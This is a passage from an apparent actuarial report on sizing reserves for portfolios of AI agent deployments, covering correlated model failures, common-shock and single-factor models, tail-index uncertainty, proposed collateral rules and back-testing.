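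Menlo Ventures is a substantial investor in Anthropic (TechBriefly, 2025). A survey by another investor, a16z, puts OpenAI's share of enterprise spending at about 56%, roughly twice Menlo's figure. The surveys agree more closely on the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reports that chief information officers expected OpenAI to have 53% of the market in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, a total of 89%. If an insurer's 1,000 deployments followed Menlo's shares, a fault at the largest provider could reach 400 of them, compared with 530 under the chief information officers' forecast. The insurer should therefore use the shares in its own portfolio, which the inventory supplies, rather than those in a market survey.

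Two deployments with different base models may still stop together because they use the same data centre. Trout and colleagues put the combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google at roughly 60% of the cloud capacity that agents run on.

Several facts make joint failure less likely than these shares suggest. Each provider maintains several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available (Fortune, 2026). Trout and colleagues say that most application developers keep a backup model from a different provider ready. Developers also rebuild much of the technology every few months, which gives a hidden flaw less time to cause damage.

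Using several model families and patching quickly do protect against correlated failures, but both protections are easy to overrate. EMARKETER reports that the share of chief information officers testing or running at least three model families rose from 68% to 81% in a year. A firm can do that by assigning each family to a different task, such as coding or customer service, with no backup for any of them. Fast patching also carries a risk, since the system that delivers a repair within hours can deliver a faulty update just as quickly.

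### What studies of shared errors show

Using several companies' models prevents fewer joint failures if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested for this tendency in over 350 models. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On a leaderboard run by the AI company Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

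Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, by about two percentage points on HELM and seven on Hugging Face. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies, so using better models may reduce diversity. Random choice is a low baseline, though, because one wrong answer is often more tempting than the others, and people would tend to pick it too.

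Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each employer used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers' choices had been independent, the figure would have been 0.3%. Screening applicants is closer to a business decision than answering exam questions is, but the models were presumably right to reject some of those applicants.

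Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. These models are old by now, and the measure also raises the correlation because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Two models that answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias.

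*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) is the most useful study for sizing a reserve because it counts how often every model fails at once. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 got the same 17 problems (5.2%) wrong. A Gaussian copula fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. The copula was accurate for two models, but its underestimate grew as models were added, and for all 67 the actual rate of joint failure was about 2.5 times the predicted rate.

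Seventeen problems is a small sample, so the true rate could be anywhere between 3% and 8%. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong at once. But Chen found a similar excess in programming, where 18 models all failed the same five of 63 problems. No multiple-choice science question was missed by every model, but when the models had to write their own answers to 79 of those questions, they all failed the same ten. Agents mostly do open-ended work, so multiple-choice tests probably understate how often they fail together.

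These percentages can't be used directly in a reserve calculation. In a test, every model gets the same question, whereas 1,000 deployments do different jobs at different times. A shared weakness costs money only if the agents encounter the situation that triggers it, have permission to do damage and get past the operator's safeguards. The models also make mistakes on a sizeable share of the test questions, and the correlation between such common mistakes may differ from the correlation between failures that happen at a few deployments in 100 each year.

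The tests could just as easily understate how often agents fail together. They compare different models, while the agents in a portfolio may all share one. They also leave out outages, withdrawals and court rulings, which can affect many deployments without any model making a mistake. The studies are good evidence that switching providers doesn't make errors independent, but they don't measure the correlation of losses.

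### A single-factor model

Correlation can enter a reserve calculation in two main ways. In the first, every deployment shares a background condition that makes some years worse than others. For example, a new model version might be slightly more error-prone, or attackers might be unusually active.

Suppose each of 1,000 deployments has a 2% chance a year of a failure that costs $50,000. (This is half the failure rate used earlier, and all the figures are illustrative.) The expected loss is $1m a year. A single-factor model then works as follows:

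1. Draw one number M for the year from a standard normal distribution. It represents conditions that all deployments share.
2. Draw a separate number e for each deployment from the same distribution.
3. Give each deployment a score of √ρ × M + √(1 − ρ) × e, where ρ is the latent correlation, meaning the correlation between any two deployments' scores.
4. Count a failure if the score is below −2.05, which happens 2% of the time.

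In the worst year in 200, M is −2.58. Each deployment's chance of failing in that year is:

p = Φ( (−2.05 + 2.58 × √ρ) / √(1 − ρ) )

Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. If ρ is 0.2, the expression in brackets is −1.01 and p is 15.7%. About 157 deployments fail, at a cost of $7.8m.

| Latent correlation | Chance that a second deployment fails, given that one has | 99.5% VaR |
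|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | $1.6m |
| 0.05 | 2.7% | $3.2m |
| 0.2 | 5.5% | $7.8m |
| 0.5 | 17% | $18.6m |

The first row allows for random variation in individual failures, which the formula ignores. Allowing for it in the other rows would add only a few per cent. The expected loss is $1m in every row, so an operator that looked only at average costs would see no difference between the rows.

The international formula for banks' credit-risk capital uses the same model, with a correlation between 0.12 and 0.24 for loans to large companies. Regulators could draw on decades of defaults to choose that range, but nobody has a comparable record for agents.

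The latent correlation is easy to confuse with the ordinary correlation between failures, which is calculated by recording each failure as 1 and each non-failure as 0. When failures are rare, the ordinary correlation is much smaller. Here, a latent correlation of 0.2 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.036. An operator that calculated 0.036 from its logs and used it as ρ in the formula would get a VaR of $2.8m instead of $7.8m. Chen warns against the same mistake, which made the copula appear to be wrong by a factor of 32 instead of 2.5 on the mathematics problems.

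### A common-shock model

The single-factor model is a Gaussian copula with the same correlation for every pair, so it shares the weakness that hurt mortgage investors in 2008. It makes bad years gradually worse but assigns very little probability to a sudden event that stops hundreds of deployments. A common-shock model adds that event directly. Ordinary failures remain independent, but an occasional shock makes a fixed number of deployments fail together.

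A shock that causes 300 failures among the same 1,000 deployments, as in the faulty-update scenario, adds $15m to the $1m lost to ordinary failures, so a year with a shock costs about $16m.

| Yearly chance of the shock | Expected loss | 99.5% VaR | 99.5% ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0m | $1.6m | $1.7m |
| 0.4% | $1.06m | $1.8m | $13.2m |
| 1% | $1.15m | $16.0m | $16.2m |

Value at risk (VaR) at the 99.5% level depends almost entirely on whether the annual chance of a shock is above or below 0.5%. If the chance is 0.4%, the shock falls just beyond that level and barely affects VaR. It still raises expected shortfall (ES), because shock years make up four fifths of the worst 0.5% of years. Since nobody can tell a rate of one in 250 years from one in 100, ES is the better basis for a reserve against shocks.

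The model also shows why correlations between pairs aren't enough to size a reserve. If a shock with a 1% yearly chance can hit any 300 deployments, the ordinary correlation between two deployments' failures is 0.038. In the single-factor model with a latent correlation of 0.2, it is 0.036. An operator could hardly use its records to tell the two cases apart, but the required reserve is $16m with the shock and $7.8m in the single-factor model.

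Chen proves that the failure rates of single models and pairs cannot determine how often three or more fail together. Suppose, for example, that three agents each fail half the time and any two fail together a quarter of the time. If the agents are independent, all three fail together one time in eight. But the same rates also hold if there are four equally likely outcomes: all three fail, or only the first, only the second or only the third does. In that case, all three fail together one time in four.

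Chen also uses a common-shock model to explain the 67-model result. It assumes that some problems are so hard that every model fails, and that the models fail independently on the rest. Under these assumptions, the true chance that all models fail approaches the share of those hard problems as the number of models grows. A Gaussian copula fitted to the same pairs of models predicts a chance that shrinks towards zero.

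The single-factor model reasonably describes gradual changes in the quality of a base model or in the number of attacks. The shock model is better for a bad update, an outage or a forced withdrawal. An operator facing both kinds of risk should use both models, because a reserve based on only one would leave out part of the risk. Both models here fix the cost of a failure at $50,000, and heavy-tailed severities would raise all the figures.

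### Why a larger fleet does not remove the risk

Insurers usually expect the average loss per policy to become steadier as they add policies. To see when this fails, let σ² be the variance of one deployment's yearly loss, r the ordinary correlation between two deployments' losses, and n the number of deployments.

1. The variance of the total loss is nσ² from the single deployments plus n(n − 1)rσ² from the pairs.
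2. The average loss is the total divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the total divided by n².
3. This gives σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)rσ².

The first term disappears as n grows, but the second approaches rσ². In the example, σ is $7,000. With the correlation of 0.036 from the single-factor model, the standard deviation of the average loss changes as follows:

| Deployments | Independent | Correlation of 0.036 |
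|---|---|---|
| 1 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| 100 | $700 | $1,490 |
| 1,000 | $221 | $1,340 |
| 10,000 | $70 | $1,325 |

Growing from 1,000 to 10,000 deployments has almost no effect in the last column. The 1,000 correlated deployments provide about as much diversification as 27 independent ones. An insurer that sells more policies for agents on the same base model therefore needs to increase its capital almost in proportion to the number of policies.

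Nagaraj and Lee reach the same conclusion for expected shortfall (ES), proving that a shared base model sets a minimum ES per agent, however large the group becomes. Likewise, in the common-shock model, a shock with a 1% yearly chance that always hits 30% of deployments keeps the 99.5% ES at about $16,000 per deployment, whether there are 1,000 or 10,000 deployments. Without the shock, it would fall from about $1,700 with 1,000 deployments to $1,200 with 10,000. Nagaraj and Lee's parameters are also illustrative, and they leave open how to fit their model to real deployments.

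Nagaraj and Lee calculate the expected harm from one agent by multiplying the chance of a harmful action, its severity and the number of systems it reaches. All three may rise together in bad conditions, which bankers call wrong-way risk. Suppose each factor, in its own units, is 1 in a good year and 3 in a bad year, and good and bad years are equally common. Each factor averages 2, and multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of 8. The true expected loss is the average of 1 and 27, which is 14. An operator that estimated the three factors separately would set even its provision for expected losses too low.

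Attackers make it riskier for many agents to share a base model. A flaw in the model is worth more to an attacker if more agents run on it, but may cost no more to find. Nagaraj and Lee show that the minimum ES per agent can then rise as the group grows. In the common-shock table, the chance of a shock doesn't depend on how many deployments share the model. That assumption is reasonable for accidents but may be optimistic for attacks.

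### What using several models buys

An operator that splits its deployments between two base models halves the size of the largest single-model shock but also doubles the number of models that can suffer one. Suppose a shock to either model now causes 150 failures instead of 300, and that the two models' shocks are independent:

| Yearly chance of a shock to each model | VaR, one model | VaR, two models | ES, one model | ES, two models |
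|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $16.0m | $8.7m | $16.2m | $8.9m |
| 0.4% | $1.8m | $8.4m | $13.2m | $8.7m |

If the chance of a shock is 1%, splitting nearly halves the requirement on either measure. If it is 0.4%, splitting reduces ES by a third but raises VaR more than fourfold, because the chance of at least one shock rises to 0.8%, above the 0.5% threshold. An operator that set its reserve by VaR would have a reason to keep all its agents on one model, which is another argument for ES.

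The benefit shrinks if both models share causes of failure. Suppose that 0.6 percentage points of the 1% came from events that hit both at once, such as a flaw in a common protocol. A year with 300 joint failures would still have a 0.6% chance, and VaR would be $15.8m. Having models from different companies helps with some causes and not with others:

| Cause | Another model from the same provider | A model from another provider |
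|---|---|---|
| Bad update to one model | Usually helps | Helps |
| Provider outage | May not help | Helps, unless both use the same cloud host |
| Order against one model | Helped in June 2026 | Helps |
| Flaw in a shared tool or protocol | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |
| Ruling that expands liability | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

A second model can also fail more often than the first. In the example, splitting reduces the VaR-based reserve by $7.3m when the chance of a shock is 1%, which saves about $440,000 a year at a 6% cost of capital. If the second model fails at 3% of its 500 deployments a year instead of 2%, the five extra failures cost $250,000 and splitting still saves money. If it fails at 4%, the ten extra failures cost $500,000, and it would be cheaper for the operator to keep only the first model and hold the larger reserve.

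An operator can keep a second model as a backup instead of splitting the work. A backup limits the cost of an outage or a withdrawal, as in the Fable 5 example, but it cannot reverse a payment the first model has already made. The operator also has to test the backup on real tasks beforehand. Otherwise, an outage would move hundreds of deployments onto an untested model on the same day, which could itself cause joint failures.

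A third arrangement uses one model to check another's actions. The check fails when both models accept the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance of this from each model's error rate, p₁ and p₂, and the ordinary correlation r between their errors:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r × √( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) )

Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. They conclude that a checker's accuracy matters more than which family it comes from.

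That conclusion may not hold for rare failures. If both models have an error rate of 2%, independent errors would coincide only 0.04% of the time, so nearly all joint errors come from the correlation. Reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower the rate of joint errors from 0.75% to 0.55%, a fall of about a quarter. Gorbett and colleagues measured much more common mistakes, so it is unknown whether using models from different families reduces the correlation that much for rare and costly actions.

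### Estimating the correlation

An operator's logs can reveal the gradual kind of dependence. If failures are independent, the variance of the monthly count is about equal to its average. Suppose 1,000 deployments record 50 minor failures a month on average, with a variance of 150. Independent failures would have a variance of 47.5. The ordinary correlation is the proportional excess divided by n − 1:

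r = (150/47.5 − 1) / 999 = 0.002

This corresponds to a latent correlation of about 0.01. A correlation that small can triple the variance of the monthly count but add little to the reserve. In the single-factor example, it would raise VaR only from $1.6m to about $2m.

Short records limit this method. With two years of monthly counts, the variance of independent failures could exceed its expected value by up to two thirds by chance. Growth in use and seasonal peaks also increase the variance, so the operator should count failures per task and compare deployments that share a model version with those that don't. If failures cluster only within a version, the base model is the likely cause. If they cluster across versions, the operator should look for a shared tool, cloud host or type of attack. Minor failures may also behave differently from costly ones, which is another reason to treat the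 result as a minimum.

Logs from ordinary months contain almost no information about shocks, so the operator has to estimate those separately, using records of outages and withdrawals. Pooling three large providers over three years gives nine provider-years of data. If the June 2026 order is the only forced withdrawal in that period, the best estimate is one per provider every nine years. The 95% interval runs from about once in 360 years to more than once every two years, so the record is too short to rule out either a negligible risk or a routine one.

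Past outages give better information about how widely a failure spreads than about how often failures happen. For each outage, the operator can check which of its deployments depended on the failed service, whether their backups took over and how long they were down. This check often takes only a few hours of staff time. It can also reveal links that the inventory missed, such as two suppliers whose agents run on the same model.

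Joint tests are the best way to study shared mistakes. The operator copies a sample of its deployments into a safe environment, gives them all the same trigger, such as a malicious email or a corrupted file, and counts how many do damage. It should record the whole distribution of that count, not just the correlation between pairs, because Chen's results show how much pairwise correlations can leave out. The agents should also carry out the task in full, since multiple-choice questions missed the joint failures that appeared when models had to write their own answers.

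If none of 300 such triggers makes more than half of the sample fail, the true share of triggers that would do so could still be as high as 1% (at 95% confidence). That limit holds only if the tested triggers resemble those that agents will meet in use. To convert the share into a yearly chance of a shock, the operator would also need to know how many new triggers reach all its deployments in a year. With ten a year, a 1% share would mean a shock about once in ten years, which is too often to ignore. Lowering the upper limit to one shock in 200 years would take about 6,000 tests with no such failure, so for most operators the reserve will still depend on a judgement about the shock rate.

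## Calculating the reserve for an example portfolio

A reserve for the 1,000 deployments has to cover both a year in which a single ordinary failure causes an enormous loss and a year in which a shared fault makes hundreds of agents fail together. Zhu recommends the same division for insurers, with a routine part that resembles professional liability and a catastrophe part that resembles a widespread cyber event. The calculation below estimates the two parts separately and then combines them. All figures for the portfolio are illustrative.

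### The procedure

1. Fix the horizon and the confidence level. The example uses one year and 99.5%.
2. Estimate the ordinary part. With 50 losses a year above $10,000 and a fitted tail index of 1.5, it is $6.1m.
3. Add the shared fault at its full cost. A faulty update that causes 300 losses of $50,000 costs $15m. Its assumed chance is 1% a year.
4. Decide how much credit to take for diversification. The example takes none, so the total is $21.1m.
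5. Allow for error in the tail index. This raises the ordinary part to about $10m and the total to $25m.
6. Apply any limits that a contract or a technical control puts on losses, and recalculate.
7. Record each judgement, who made it, and how the total changes if it is wrong.

About $1.65m of the total is the provision: $1.5m for ordinary losses and 1% of $15m for the shared fault. The rest is capital.

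### Combining the two parts

Step 4 has several possible answers:

| Method | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | $21.1m | $39.5m |
| Square-root formula, correlation 0.25 | $17.5m | $31.8m |
| Square-root formula, correlation 0 | $16.2m | $28.7m |
| Independent parts, calculated directly | $16.4m | about $25m |

The last row is based on the probability of each possible total, calculated from the two distributions. The square-root formula gives a result close to that row at an index of 1.5 but well above it at 1.2, so its accuracy at 1.5 is partly luck.

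Simple addition provides for a shared fault and a one-in-200 ordinary loss in the same year. If the two are independent and the index is 1.5, a reserve of $21.1m would run out only about once in 1,600 years. If the index is 1.2, the same reserve would run out about once in 150 years. The operator also has little evidence that the two are independent, and a weaker base model could make both kinds of failure more common. Simple addition gives a reserve about $4.7m larger than the direct calculation does, which seems reasonable while the evidence is this thin.

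Step 3 uses the full cost of the shared fault because the fault's own VaR can be misleading. If the chance of the fault is 0.4% instead of 1%, its 99.5% VaR is zero, and adding the two VaRs gives only $6.1m. The combined VaR is actually about $15m, because years with a shared fault account for 0.4 of the 0.5 percentage points in which the reserve may fail, so the reserve has to cover all but the worst 0.1% of ordinary years.

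### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from $21.1m and using simple addition.

| Input | Value used | Alternative | Reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail index | 1.5 | 1.2 | $39.5m |
| Tail index | 1.5 | 2 | $17.0m |
| Time until the faulty update is withdrawn | 22 hours | One week | $31.1m |
| Time until the faulty update is withdrawn | 22 hours | 11 hours | $15.3m |
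| Confidence level | 99.5% | 99.9% | $30.1m |
| Ordinary losses per year | 50 | 100 | $25.4m |
| Limit on each loss | None | $2m | $18.7m |

The total depends most on the tail index. One year of losses is consistent with any index from about 1.08 to 1.92, which puts the total anywhere between $17m and $70m. The index could in principle be even lower. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* notes that cost overruns on IT projects can have an index of 1 or less. At an index of 1, the total would be about $120m.

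The time until withdrawal has the second-largest effect on the reserve, and the operator can shorten it. If the operator can detect and block a bad update within 11 hours, the reserve falls by $5.8m, which saves about $350,000 a year at a 6% cost of capital. The operator will not be able to determine the tail index soon with a comparable effort.

### Allowing for an uncertain tail index

A reserve calculated from an estimated index fails more often than its label suggests. Some firms will overestimate the index and some will underestimate it, but those that hold too little fail much more often than the others are spared. Gerrard and Tsanakas (2010), in *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty*, calculate the size of this effect. For a Pareto distribution with a known minimum, the true chance that the next loss exceeds the estimated threshold is:

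(1 + ln(1/q)/n)^(−n)

Here q is the intended chance of exceeding the threshold, and n is the number of past losses used in the estimate. The formula does not use the true index, so a firm can calculate the correction without knowing it. A threshold meant to have a 0.5% chance of being exceeded has a 1.42% chance when it is estimated from ten past losses, and a 0.65% chance when it is estimated from 50.

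The correction is larger for the example because its reserve depends on a rarer loss. At 50 losses a year, only one loss in 10,000 should exceed the one-in-200-year loss. With q = 0.0001 and n = 50, the true chance is about 0.00021 per loss, or 1.07% a year. A reserve labelled "one in 200" would therefore fall short about once in 94 years.

Gerrard and Tsanakas offer two remedies. One is to aim for a stricter level, chosen so that the true chance of failure matches the target. In the example, that level is the loss that only about one in 24,700 should exceed, which raises the figure from $4.6m to $8.5m. Adding $1.5m for the year's other losses gives the $10m in step 5.

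The other remedy keeps the confidence level and replaces the fitted distribution with a predictive distribution, which averages over the plausible values of the index. With a prior that adds no outside information, the predictive distribution gives the same $8.5m. Gerrard and Tsanakas prefer this remedy for regulation, because a supervisor could hardly set a different confidence level for every firm. If the operator also counts the cyber and banking evidence as ten imaginary losses with an index of 1, the ordinary part rises to about $15m and the total to $30m.

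Averaging raises the figure because a low index does more harm than a high one does good. Suppose the index is equally likely to be 1.2 or 1.8:

| | Index 1.2 | Index 1.8 | Equal chance of each | Index 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected ordinary losses per year | $3.0m | $1.1m | $2.1m | $1.5m |
| One-in-200-year single loss | $21.5m | $1.7m | $12.2m | $4.6m |

The average index is 1.5 in both of the last two columns, but uncertainty about the index raises the expected loss by more than a third and multiplies the extreme loss by 2.6. Nearly all the chance of a $12.2m loss comes from the possibility that the index is 1.2. Taleb (2016) proves in *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws* that such uncertainty raises both the mean and, far enough into the tail, the expected shortfall, provided every possible index is above 1. An operator that runs the calculation once with its best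 estimate will therefore set its provision too low, as well as its reserve.

Many actuaries allow for uncertainty by bootstrapping, which repeatedly simulates new data from the fitted model and re-estimates the parameters. In *Parameter uncertainty and reserve risk under Solvency II*, Fröhlich and Weng (2016) interpret the 99.5% standard as including estimation error, and find that bootstrapping does not meet it even for a simple model with normally distributed losses. If the original sample happens to contain no very large loss, most samples simulated from the model fitted to it will also lack one.

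Sharing data among firms would reduce the uncertainty more directly, but Gerrard and Tsanakas point out that firms estimating from the same data make the same error, so they may all run short of reserves at the same time.

### What a limit does to the figure

Suppose the holder is an insurer that pays at most $2m for any one loss. The ordinary part falls to between $3m and $4m at an index of 1.5:

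| | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary part, no limit | $6.1m | $24.5m |
| Ordinary part, $2m limit per loss | about $3.7m | about $5.7m |
| Average yearly losses above the limit | $71,000 | $870,000 |

The limit reduces the shortfall that a wrong tail index could cause from $18.4m to about $2m. The insurer therefore has much less need to know the tail accurately, and it can add the limit to its contracts immediately, whereas gathering enough data to estimate the tail would take decades.

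The uncertainty has moved to the customers, who now bear every dollar above $2m. The last row of the table shows that their expected cost differs twelvefold between the two indices. They also have less information than the insurer, since each sees only its own losses. An operator that bears its own losses can put itself in the insurer's position by buying cover for everything above $2m, if anyone will sell it. The seller then has to estimate the tail, and will probably charge for the uncertainty.

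A limit per loss does not reduce the insurer's payments for the shared fault, because each of the 300 losses is only $50,000. Reducing them requires a limit per event or per year. An insurer that capped its payments at $10m per event would need $13.7m in total at an index of 1.5, and customers would have to absorb the other $5m in losses from the faulty update.

Where technical limits work, they are better for everyone than contracts. A daily cap on an agent's payouts prevents losses above the cap, while a contract only determines who bears them.

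### VaR, expected shortfall and a floor

Expected shortfall (ES) suits the shared fault because, unlike VaR, it does not drop to zero when the assumed chance of the fault falls just below 0.5%. At a 1% chance, the fault's 99.5% ES is $15m. Adding the ES figures of the two parts also never understates the ES of the whole portfolio.

The ordinary part is harder because its 99.5% ES rises from about $15m at an index of 1.5 to about $132m at 1.2, which takes the total based on ES from $30m to $147m. A change of one and a half standard errors in the estimated index isn't a sensible reason for an operator to raise its reserve fivefold. With the $2m limit, the ES of the ordinary part is about $4.2m at an index of 1.5, only slightly above its VaR. ES is therefore the better measure for a holder whose losses are capped. An operator with uncapped losses would do better to use VaR for the ordinary part,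 with the correction for parameter uncertainty, and to enter the shared fault at full cost.

Neither measure directly controls how much creditors recover when the money runs out. To control this, *Capital Requirements and Claims Recovery* (2021) proposes a second condition, which requires the chance of covering less than a chosen fraction of liabilities to stay below a stricter level. Suppose the operator must also be able to pay at least half of its losses in 99.9% of years. At an index of 1.5, the one-in-1,000-year total is about $18m, so a $9m reserve would meet the condition and $21.1m easily does. At an index of 1.2, the condition would require a reserve of about $43m, more than simple addition gives. Customers whose money the agents handle have good reason to want such a condition.

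The board should see a central figure of $25m, a range of $17m to $70m and a floor of $15m for the example portfolio, because a single number would leave out most of the uncertainty. The range comes from the 95% interval for the tail index. The floor is what the shared fault would cost if it occurred, and it depends only on the number of exposed deployments and the cost of each failure. It doesn't use the tail index, annual rate or correlation, so nobody can lower the reserve below $15m by arguing that the fault is a one-in-250-year event. Both inputs can still be wrong, but an operator can check the number of deployments against its inventory and the cost of each failure against its repair bills.

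### Holding too much and holding too little

Raising the reserve from $21.1m to $39.5m costs about $1.1m a year at a 6% cost of capital. If the tail index is 1.2, the larger reserve reduces the yearly chance of running out from about 0.65% to 0.27%. Dividing the cost by this reduction gives a break-even of roughly $290m, so the extra money is worth holding only if running out would do more damage than that to the firm and anyone else whose losses it counts. If the index is 1.5, the chance of running out is already so small that the break-even is nearly $3bn.

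An operator whose agents can damage only its own records might therefore hold the lower amount, arrange a credit line and spend some of the difference on faster detection. If an insurer or a firm whose agents hold customers' money fails, others bear much of the cost, so such a company will tend to hold too little if it sets its own reserve.

Extra capital also reduces risk less when the tail is heavier, so the firms that most need capital get the least protection from each dollar they add. *Sharp large deviation estimates for heavy-tailed extrema* (2025) finds that, for insurers ruined by their largest claim, the tail index determines how much extra capital improves solvency. For a single Pareto loss, doubling the reserve divides the chance of exceeding it by 2.8 at an index of 1.5, but by only 2.3 at an index of 1.2, where the tail is heavier.

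### Published rules for agent collateral

Several research groups have proposed rules for the money that should stand behind an agent. Most of the rules deal with collateral, which the agent's provider pledges and loses if the agent fails. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, give the most explicit formula. It applies to jobs in which an agent handles a user's money before anyone can check the result. The provider posts collateral D, and an underwriter charges a premium and covers the rest:

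D = M / (1 + e^(−s(p − m)))

Premium = p × (M − D) × (1 + λ)

M is the money at stake and p is the estimated chance of failure. The midpoint m is the chance of failure at which the provider must post half of M as collateral, and s sets how sharply the collateral rises around m. λ is a margin for capital, expenses and profit. For a $20,000 payment with p = 15%, m = 20% and s = 10, the collateral is about $7,550 and the premium without the margin is about $1,870.

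Hua and colleagues tested the rule on 5,000 simulated jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. With accurate risk estimates and no margin, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs, their losses fell by 61%, and the underwriter ended with a deficit of $1,412. A 10% margin left it with a surplus of $3,419. At a 100% margin, users bought cover for only 12.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. When the underwriter missed every real risk, its deficit reached $67,483, while the share of jobs covered rose to 82% because cover was cheap.

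Hua and colleagues conclude from the first deficit that a fair premium cannot cover tail losses, but their formulas make the underwriter's expected profit zero in that case, so a small deficit could be bad luck. The simulated jobs also fail independently, which is a more serious limitation. An underwriter cannot use a rule that sets collateral job by job to calculate how much it needs if a shared base model makes hundreds of jobs fail on the same day.

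The rule also needs careful tuning, because the settings above require 12% collateral even for a job with no risk. The example portfolio has about two losses per million tasks, so a $20,000 payment would require about $2,400 in collateral for an expected loss of about four cents. A steepness of 50 would reduce the collateral to about a dollar. In the simulation, the probability that a provider would post collateral fell from 90% to 10% as the requirement rose, but that pattern is an assumption.

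A premium of this type underpriced the tail in the solvency simulation by Xu and colleagues. In their database example, the premium was $3,732, below the expected loss of $6,453. This gap is only weak evidence of underpricing, because collateral is supposed to pay part of the loss. The simulation result is more worrying, though it depends on assumed severities.

The other proposals give less detail about amounts. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), a provider promises a fixed payout for each proven violation and must deposit enough for at least one payout before users start. All sessions draw on the same deposit. If the payout were $50,000 and the faulty update produced 300 valid claims, the minimum deposit would pay one of them. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) sets spending ceilings by tier and suggests enforcing them with bonds or escrow,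 but leaves the design of these mechanisms for later work.

*Insuring Every Action* (2026) instead proposes setting aside a cautious reserve for each action before the agent carries it out. If the reserve exceeds the remaining budget, the agent takes a safe default action or refers the decision upward. Agents that share a budget also share one ledger, so two of them cannot spend the same remaining dollar. If each of 300 actions has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of costing more than its reserve, the chance that any of them does is at most 0.3%. This limit holds even if the actions fail together, so the method needs no estimate of correlation. It leaves a lot of money idle, however, because the system does not immediately return the unused part of a reserve to the budget. It also depends on a reliable upper estimate for each action, which is feasible for a payment of known size but much harder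 for a command that could delete a database.

Locking up money can even weaken the incentive it is meant to create. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models providers that post a stake and may be tempted to cheat. If the money has valuable uses elsewhere, a larger stake can increase the temptation, because a provider that stays honest keeps its money tied up. In the model, however, a larger stake never widens the range of conditions in which cheating is profitable. The result therefore supports letting providers post assets that earn a return, but only weakly supports smaller stakes.

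## Testing the figure and revising it

The $25m reserve for the example portfolio should be enough in 199 years out of 200. The usual check on such a figure is back-testing, which compares a model's earlier forecasts with what happened. At this confidence level, back-testing would take more than a century to produce a useful result, so an operator has to test the parts of the calculation separately. The operator also has to recalculate often, because agents change much faster than records of their losses build up. All figures for the portfolio are illustrative.

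### Counting breaches

A breach is a year in which losses exceed the reserve. If the annual chance of a breach is 0.5%, as intended, an operator will go ten years without one 95% of the time (0.995^10). If the chance is actually 2%, four times the intended rate, it will still go ten years without a breach 82% of the time (0.98^10). For an operator that initially considered the two rates equally likely, ten years without a breach would raise confidence in the lower rate only from 50% to 54%.

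A breach would be stronger evidence. The chance of at least one in ten years is 4.9% at the intended rate and 18% at the higher rate of 2%, so the operator's confidence in the intended rate would fall from 50% to 21%. But by then the reserve would already have run out. Ruling out the 2% rate with 95% confidence would take 149 years without a breach. Banks can back-test their trading models because a daily VaR gives them about 250 tests a year.

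Pooling operators' records helps less if their bad years are correlated. Fifty operators with ten years of data each have 500 operator-years, which should contain 2.5 breaches at the intended rate and ten at the higher one. That difference would distinguish the two rates fairly well if the operators' bad years were independent. If they all use the same base model, the pooled record might show no breaches for nine years and then 20 in the tenth, all from one event.

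An operator can also test the same model at a lower level, for example by forecasting a monthly loss that actual losses should exceed in one month out of ten. Over three years, a sound model would have 3.6 breaches on average. If the operator rejected the model at eight or more breaches, it would wrongly reject a sound model about 2% of the time, but it would catch a model with twice the intended breach rate only 43% of the time. A model can forecast ordinary months well and still be badly wrong about the worst year in 200.

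### What an operator can test within months

**Frequency** is the quickest input to test. At 50 losses a year, the operator should record about 25 in six months, and random variation would usually keep the count between 16 and 35. If the true frequency had doubled, the operator would record about 50. Shared conditions can make counts more variable, but even if they tripled the variance, the top of the usual range would rise only to about 42, still below 50.

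**Severity.** The operator can compare the sizes of ordinary losses with the fitted distribution, but this says little about the tail:

| | Tail index 1.5 | Tail index 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $15,900 | $17,800 |
| Losses above $46,000, out of 50 | 5 | 8 |
| Reserve, by simple addition | $21.1m | $39.5m |

A median loss of $40,000 would clearly show that the fitted distribution is wrong. But eight losses above $46,000 would be weak evidence for the lower index, because eight or more would occur in about one year in eight even if the index were 1.5.

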